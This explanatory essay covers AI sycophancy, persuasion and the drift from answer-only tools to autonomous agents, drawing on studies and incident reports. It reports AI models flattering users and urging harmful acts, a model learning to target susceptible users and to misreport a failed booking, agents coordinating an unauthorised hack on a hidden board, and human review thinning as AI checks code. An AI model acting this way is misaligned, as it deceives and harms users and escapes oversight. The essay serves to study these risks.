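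OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and thumbs-up feedback has the rest, the frank reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A small change in the weights can therefore favor flattery without anyone deciding to reward it.

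According to OpenAI, the updated model not only complimented people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Much of this harm comes from reading an answer. Advice to act on impulse could also cause harm when people followed it.

The checks before release missed the problem for different reasons. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally had good results. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well.

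Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but neither account estimates how many took bad advice. The episode is therefore much better evidence of an omitted side effect than of how much harm the omission did.

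OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that people soon regret. But someone who wrongly blames a friend for a quarrel may stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that agreed, and the friend has no way to rate the answer. OpenAI later went further and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the trial with users looks good.

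### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version of this problem in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had trained it to be safe. A language model played the users and rated the small model's replies. Each round of training made thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely.

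In the setting closest to a chatbot without tools, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. At first, every user rewarded encouragement, and within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging them.

Many real people would not reward such advice, so the researchers also ran versions in which only some users did. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart from background descriptions, which portrayed some users as independent and others as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. Treating the two groups differently was the only way to get the highest reward, so the model learned to do so without being told to look for susceptible people.

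Harm that affects only a few users is hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and it scored no differently from the original model.

Two attempted repairs did not work reliably. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful advice but made the model look safer on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it backfired in a separate setting where the chatbot's booking tool always failed. With the filter, the chatbot stopped falsely telling users that it had booked their trip and learned to talk them out of going instead.

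When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so the reasoning did not expose the problem either.

The experiment used simulated users, whose weaknesses the researchers had written in, so it shows what training on approval can produce but not how often it does. OpenAI did not report that GPT-4o targeted particular users. But training on real people's ratings can also go wrong. Wen and colleagues found that it made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

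### Was user approval the cause?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the obvious explanation for these cases, that models flatter people because people reward flattery. It used three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model learns to predict text in the first stage and learns from example questions and answers in the second. It learns which of two answers a judge prefers only in the third. Two of the three models then had a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

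The tests measured three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects, taking the user's side on a matter of opinion, and protecting the user's self-image when giving personal advice. These are the averages for the three models.

| Kind of sycophancy | After learning to predict text | After example answers | After preferences | Finished model |
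|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The models showed most of their sycophancy before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of example answers probably matters more than users' taste for praise.

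These findings weaken the simple explanation based on approval, but they fit the more general claim about objectives. A model that learns to match example answers will copy any flattery in them unless the training penalises it. The findings also don't rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause in the GPT-4o case. The three models learned from fixed sets of preferences, while OpenAI was comparing two versions of the same product, one of which was noticeably worse.

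The table also shows that training can reduce at least one kind of sycophancy. The model that improved most abandoned correct answers 66% of the time after the first stage of training and 43% at the end. Yet the same model became much more likely to share users' opinions. A developer who tested it only on factual questions would wrongly conclude that training had fixed the problem.

Some training is designed to reduce sycophancy. Yang and colleagues list several methods, and Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that one of them, extra training on artificial examples, reduced sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a reward signal designed to counter it.

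*Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature* which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. OpenAI described a similar trade-off in its first account, saying that qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects".

### What flattering answers do to ordinary users

Sycophancy matters only if it changes what people think or do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it was in 11 leading models. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's verdict in every case was that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the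 writer 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and half to a version that disapproved. Those who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

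In another experiment, the flattering chatbot had this effect as strongly in a neutral, machine-like style as in a warm one. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. A company that measured only satisfaction and return visits would therefore prefer the version that made people less willing to apologise.

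The experiments compared two chatbots, one that agreed and one that disagreed, so they don't show whether talking to a flattering chatbot is worse than talking to none. They also don't show which group judged the participants' own conflicts more accurately, because nobody had established who was at fault in them. The other two experiments used quarrels that the forum's users had already judged.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included a group that did not talk to an AI, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money or deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice.

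The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved people *away* from their initial leanings and brought the choices of opposing groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

The conversations probably moderated people's choices because even a flattering adviser brings up things the user had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, they also improved accuracy slightly. When the experimenters told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people lost the moderating benefit, and their choices were about as far apart as without any conversation.

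Participants also liked the extra-sycophantic version less. This seems to contradict Cheng's finding, but the two could both hold if people prefer agreement to criticism and don't want more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Their own chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

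Effects on relationships may take longer to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes five studies, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 participants. Discussing personal problems with a sycophantic AI consistently made participants feel good at the time. It didn't make them more intellectually humble or more connected to other people, and over time it made human company feel like more effort.

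### Allegations of serious harm

The most serious reports concern people in crisis. Yang and colleagues mention cases of reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, and say such cases led to lawsuits against OpenAI. A 2025 *New York Times* report about chatbot conversations that had sent people "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy.

The allegations in a lawsuit come from one side and don't establish that a chatbot caused a death, or that the person would have been safe without it. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will suffer a crisis in any week whatever the chatbot tells them, so a count of such cases can't show how many the chatbot made worse. Conversation records could show that it endorsed a delusion or encouraged a dangerous plan, which would be evidence of a serious failure even if its effect on the outcome remained uncertain.

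Controlled studies could in principle separate the chatbot's effect from other causes, but researchers can't ethically expose people in crisis to a chatbot that might make them worse. Cheng and colleagues designed their experiments to minimise risk, so we can't tell from the modest effects they measured in ordinary adults how the same behaviour affects someone who is delusional.

The findings on emotional dependence are also unsettled. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that the conditions assigned in the trial had no significant effect, but *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) says that in the same trial both the type of conversation and the choice between text and voice influenced emotional dependence.

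The first paper also reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so this pattern could arise because heavy use isolates people or because isolated people look for company.

### How far an answer can move someone

Sycophancy moves people towards what they already believe, but the arguments about boxed oracles mostly concern the ability to change someone's mind. Until recently, the main evidence on this was Yudkowsky's handful of role-plays. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, provides much better evidence from 18,978 conversations. The research comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and first appeared in June 2026.

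In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. This table shows how much each group changed people's ratings, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

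| Persuader | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to messages about as short as a debater's, sent about as slowly, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it.

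This partly supports one of Armstrong's old precautions, limiting how much an oracle can say. The restricted AI was no better than a coached champion, but that still makes it a very persuasive adviser.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This is a bad sign for answer-only designs, which rely on readers to reject bad answers, even though the experiment was about political persuasion.

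In a final experiment, an AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The amounts were small, but the money was real and the AI used only text.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation months before an election would therefore have little effect on the vote. But a brief effect can still do harm when people have to decide at once, for example if savers believe a false forecast for one afternoon and withdraw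 enough money to empty a bank.

The researchers told the AI what to argue for and how; its developers had not secretly trained it to win people over. The results therefore measure how persuasive it can be when someone asks, not what a chatbot does by default. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and a friend or a doctor might be much harder for an AI to out-persuade.

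### Following instructions in a laboratory

The harm from acting on an answer depends on whether the reader can carry it out. Developers worry in particular that a chatbot could teach a beginner to make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of that worry in a real laboratory.

One study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only half could use AI. That half had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result.

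Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hurt. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task, and beginners had trouble getting accurate help from them.

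This is good evidence that a chatbot of that period could not turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist in two months. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have missed a large effect. Within the margin of error, the chatbot group's success rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate.

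Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group reached the step. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with a slight disadvantage.

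The trial used models from mid-2025 and people with almost no relevant experience. A trained biologist might have noticed the wrong DNA sequences and got much more out of the same answers. Later models may also make fewer such mistakes.

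## Will a system built for answers be used only for answers?

The beginners in the virus trial had to carry out every instruction by hand, because a model could explain how to grow cells but couldn't do the lab work. This obstacle mostly disappears on a computer, because a language model can write the text commands that the computer runs.

Suppose an online shop stops taking orders and its owner asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot suggests a command that displays the error log. The owner runs it, pastes the result into the chat and gets another command. After six or seven rounds the shop works again. A short program could do the owner's part:

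1. Send the model the goal and a record of everything done so far.
2. Run the command that the model writes.
3. Add the result to the record and go back to step 1, unless the model has written that the job is finished.

This doesn't require retraining the model. It still takes in text and puts out text, but the model and the loop together are an agent. Karnofsky argued that anyone who could build an agent could make it a tool by having it report its plan instead of carrying it out. The change also works in reverse, so a programmer who has the tool is very close to having the agent, even if the tool is a Scientist AI's predictor.

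"Answer-only" describes what people have connected a model to, and anyone who can send the model questions from a program can change that by having the program run the answers as commands. The model has to be good enough for its commands to work, since one bad command partway through a task can ruin the rest.

### Why people might prefer an agent

The best-known argument that people will turn tool AIs into agents is in a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that agents are worth more to their users than tools are, and that they also become more intelligent.

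The economic argument is that people usually want advice as a means to something else. People who ask for directions want to arrive, and most would be happy not to drive. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the process. If a trading firm needs two seconds per trade, one for its program to choose and one for an employee to approve, then a faster program can at most double the firm's trading speed, while a rival that drops the approval doesn't have that limit.

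Keeping a person involved may eventually make the results worse as well. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as a team. At first the people chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, players increasingly won because the human on the opposing team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

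The argument about intelligence is that a system can learn much faster if it chooses what to learn from. Suppose researchers want to know the dose at which a remedy starts to damage liver cells in a dish, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. If they test doses at random, they will need something like a thousand tests to find the threshold to within a milligram, while a program that halves the remaining range with each test needs ten. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, but became better than any human only by playing against itself.

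Gwern also argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, because an agent can always choose to only answer.

This proves that agents do at least as well as answer-only systems, but not that their advantage is large. The essay also counts minor things as actions, such as choosing which part of a sentence to focus on or how long to compute. An answer-only system can do both without affecting anything outside the machine, and AlphaGo's practice games were just as harmless. Only some kinds of learning, such as the tests on liver cells, need the outside world. People can run those tests and give the system the results, but that takes longer, so much of the disagreement is about how much speed matters.

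### Stopping at oracles

Steven Byrnes (*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, 2019) accepted that there would be an economic incentive to build agents but didn't think this made oracles pointless. Byrnes started from the assumption that researchers can build a capable oracle that gives honest answers, and asked whether competition would make it useless anyway.

Byrnes points out that if the first oracle is too weak, people could ask it how to build a better oracle or a safe agent. He also argues that competition will be a problem for every safe design, because somebody will always be able to build a more powerful system by leaving out a precaution. People will have to agree to stop at some point, and he thinks oracles are a good place to stop because they could provide most of the new technology and clearer thinking that people want from AI.

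Byrnes gives two reasons why stopping at oracles might be easier than stopping later. If a company has built an agent that asks for permission before acting, a rogue employee might only have to delete the part that asks. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work. An outside inspector could also check a rule that the most advanced systems may only put pixels on a screen, but could not easily check whether an agent's effects were "low enough". Byrnes meant the rule strictly. When a reader asked whether a voice assistant that could also call an ambulance would still be an oracle, he said it would be an agent.

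Byrnes said his confidence was low, and in 2022 he added a note that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The argument about extra work now looks weakest, because the loop that repaired the online shop has only three steps. He had allowed for this, writing that there might be no barrier at all.

The argument for a clear rule has lasted better. An inspector can find out whether a model's output goes to a screen or straight to a command line. But a commenter under the post warned that people can technically remain in the loop without making much difference. If an employee copies every command from the screen and runs it unread, the company has obeyed the rule but gained little from it. The commenter also expected companies to insist after each upgrade that their system was still ordinary and narrow, especially if a competitor was about to make the same upgrade.

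### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether a general agent would be worth building. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task. Translation is his standard example. A superb translation system might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but each job begins with one text and ends with another. Training that rewards quality and efficiency would direct that knowledge to the translation, and planning to acquire more computers would only waste effort.

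One of the services would develop new services. Together, the services could eventually do everything people hoped to get from a general agent, so there would be little reason to take the extra risk of building one.

Drexler also separates developing a system from using it, which partly answers Gwern's argument about intelligence. For example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars collects data from the whole fleet, trains a new version, tests it and sends it out. The individual cars don't learn from their own trips. Exploration during development can therefore improve a product that never explores when it is used.

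His proposal isn't limited to answers, since services such as self-driving cars also act. He doesn't claim that it would be safe by default. Services could help people build dangerous agents, and several connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents. The lack of a clear line is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to write his distinction into law, but less of a problem for his forecast about what companies would find useful.

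### What happened next

For several years, events didn't fit either forecast very well. The leading language models were far more general than the separate services Drexler had pictured. One model could translate a letter, explain a tax form and write a computer program. But the models mostly answered questions, even though Gwern had argued that systems that learn from a fixed dataset would fall behind. In about 2023, someone looking back at the 2012 dispute could reasonably say that AI had turned out more general than Karnofsky's side expected and less like an agent than his critics expected.

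Gwern later added to the essay that the danger of a tool with a planner inside it had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model trained only to predict text, proved able to imitate agents. People have written many accounts of someone pursuing a goal step by step, and a model that predicts such text well can also supply the next step when a program prompts it for one.

By 2025 this worked well enough for everyday use in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company with several hundred engineers from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of code changes the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%. Its monthly spending on one coding agent, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in the nine months after July 2025.

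The company paid for unlimited use of these tools, so it was well ahead of most companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at a much wider set of code changes, between 54,000 and 162,000 per quarter. It found no traces of AI authorship in early 2024, but by the end of the study it found them in 17% of the changes. The true share is probably higher, because AI can help write code without leaving a trace.

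Gwern's economic forecast has therefore done well in software, where a program can test many actions within seconds and people can usually undo the bad ones. We can infer much less from these figures about clinics or banks. Drexler was partly right too, because coding agents arrived as products with limited jobs and their makers improve them centrally. But the same general model can do many of those jobs, so the limits come largely from the instructions and connections people give it.

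METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. An answer-only system could have described such an attack, but a person would have had to run the commands to carry it out.

### When answers outrun the people who check them

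Many coding agents still leave the last decision to a person. The agent prepares a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code), a developer submits it, and a colleague of that developer normally reviews it before it becomes part of the program. This formally resembles Karnofsky's tool, since a person chooses whether to accept what the system proposes. The company's records show how people made that choice as the number of proposals grew.

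In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The first row of this table covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
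| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

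By a rough calculation, this left about nine times as many pull requests without a human reviewer. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 had none. By April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had none. The number that received a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so people were reviewing more code than before but a much smaller share of the total.

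Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so no person made a decision about them.

The data don't show a collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

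The stable merge rate is much weaker evidence. If reviewers approve more changes without comment, bad changes will get through along with good ones, and the merge rate will still look healthy. Reverts are more informative because they come after the decision, but they count only the problems that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. Suppose an agent's change makes the online shop store card numbers without encryption. Orders still go through, so nobody notices the flaw or reverts the change until someone steals the numbers. The company's records didn't cover security incidents, hidden defects or how hard the code would be to maintain.

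The revert rate may have stayed flat because human review caught few serious mistakes in the first place, or because the AI reviewers catch about as many as human reviewers did. It may also be flat because there are mistakes that nobody has found yet. The study's results are consistent with any of these explanations.

The figure of 2.09 also does not isolate AI's contribution, because it includes everything else that changed at the company over the same months. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that AI use raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, and some stricter methods gave smaller effects. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. A pull request is a unit of activity, so twice as many may not be worth twice as much, though the changes did get larger and included more features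 and bug fixes.

AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, so people were not simply approving the AI's work without scrutiny. The decline in attention also affected code written by people.

Studies of other projects have mixed results on how closely people review AI-written code. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, 79% of the merged changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than changes from people, although they were also merged faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people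 typically reviewed AI-written changes about 8 percentage points less often than other changes, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed them. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of change.

Some of this disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. If a 100-line change gets two comments and a 400-line change gets four, the longer one has twice as many comments but half as many per line. Comments per line matter more for a reader trying to catch a dangerous line.

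### Proposals to keep AI as a tool

Several people have proposed that governments stop this drift by law. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023, revised 2025), argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building tools instead. By his definition, a tool can be highly autonomous, general or intelligent, or even any two of these, but not all three.

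This would still allow many kinds of system. An auction-bidding program acts on its own but can only bid. AlphaGo was superb at a single game. In a chapter called *Engineering the future*, Aguirre explicitly allows smart, general "oracles" that remain passive. Systems with two of the properties would need close management, and people would have to keep what he calls meaningful control. This means that they stay centrally involved and don't hand over important decisions, and that any autonomous system comes with a numerical guarantee limiting what it can do.

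Aguirre compares AI tools to a chainsaw, as opposed to a pet tiger, and doesn't claim that they are safe. One of the dangers he lists is AI that persuades and manipulates people individually, which can harm someone who only reads its answers. He thinks society's record with social media "does not bode well" for controlling this danger.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, defines tool AI more broadly in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), as any AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. He includes self-driving cars, the standard example of an agent in the older debate. He proposes that governments set safety standards, as they do for medicines and aircraft, and let companies release any system that meets them. He thinks each country would adopt such standards out of self-interest, because an AI that nobody can control is most dangerous to the country that builds it. In a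 later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he suggests using powerful neural networks to discover useful algorithms, turning those algorithms into ordinary code that people can verify, and releasing the code instead of the networks.

The most detailed version is *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that both men helped to found. It requires stronger evidence for systems that have more of Aguirre's three properties to a high degree. With one, the developer needs a safety audit before release. With two, a national authority must approve a numerical limit on the risk of major harm. With all three, the developer must provide a mathematical proof that people can control the system, including that it will never resist being switched off. The proposal would also prohibit any system above a certain amount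 of computing power until countries agreed to lift the cap.

The word "tool" now covers quite different limits, as three examples show.

| System | May only show answers | May not combine all three properties | Must be controllable, with evidence to match the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level chatbot with no other tools | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with a numerical limit on the risk |
| Self-driving car | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed after safety checks |
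| Expert-level agent for most office work | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed only with a formal proof |

One reader of Tegmark's post asked him about the arguments that tool AI only looks safer than other AI. Tegmark replied that the burden should fall on companies, as in aviation and medicine, and that a system without a numerical guarantee would stay off the market. The reader then objected that most people expect a tool to do nothing they didn't directly ask for, and that Tegmark had only renamed what researchers already call safe, aligned or controllable AI. If so, the proposal specifies what governments should demand but not how anybody could build it. Demanding a guarantee is a reasonable way to regulate, but it gives up the main attraction of Karnofsky's idea, that a tool would be safer because of how it worked.

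Another reader pointed out that a helpful enough tool could write the code for an agent that isn't a tool. Tegmark agreed that the standards would have to exclude completely unrestricted assistants.

Loops also create a problem for the three-property test. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI's o3 as an example of a system with two of the properties, generality and intelligence. If a customer puts such a model in a loop and lets it work through long tasks unsupervised, the combination also has the third, autonomy. The institute would require government approval before anyone trained a system with all three, but in this case the model was already trained, by someone else, when the customer added the autonomy. A regulator would have to keep track of what people connect to a model as well as what developers build.

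Meaningful control would also be difficult to inspect, because an inspector would need to measure how closely people had looked. At the software company, a silent approval and a careful review both counted as human approval, but Aguirre's standard would presumably accept only the careful review. He and colleagues similarly recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes may go ahead without it.

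All these plans depend on governments to enforce them, and some politicians have asked for a different limit. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban limits how capable a system may be, but it would still let a company connect a chatbot that is legal today to a command line.
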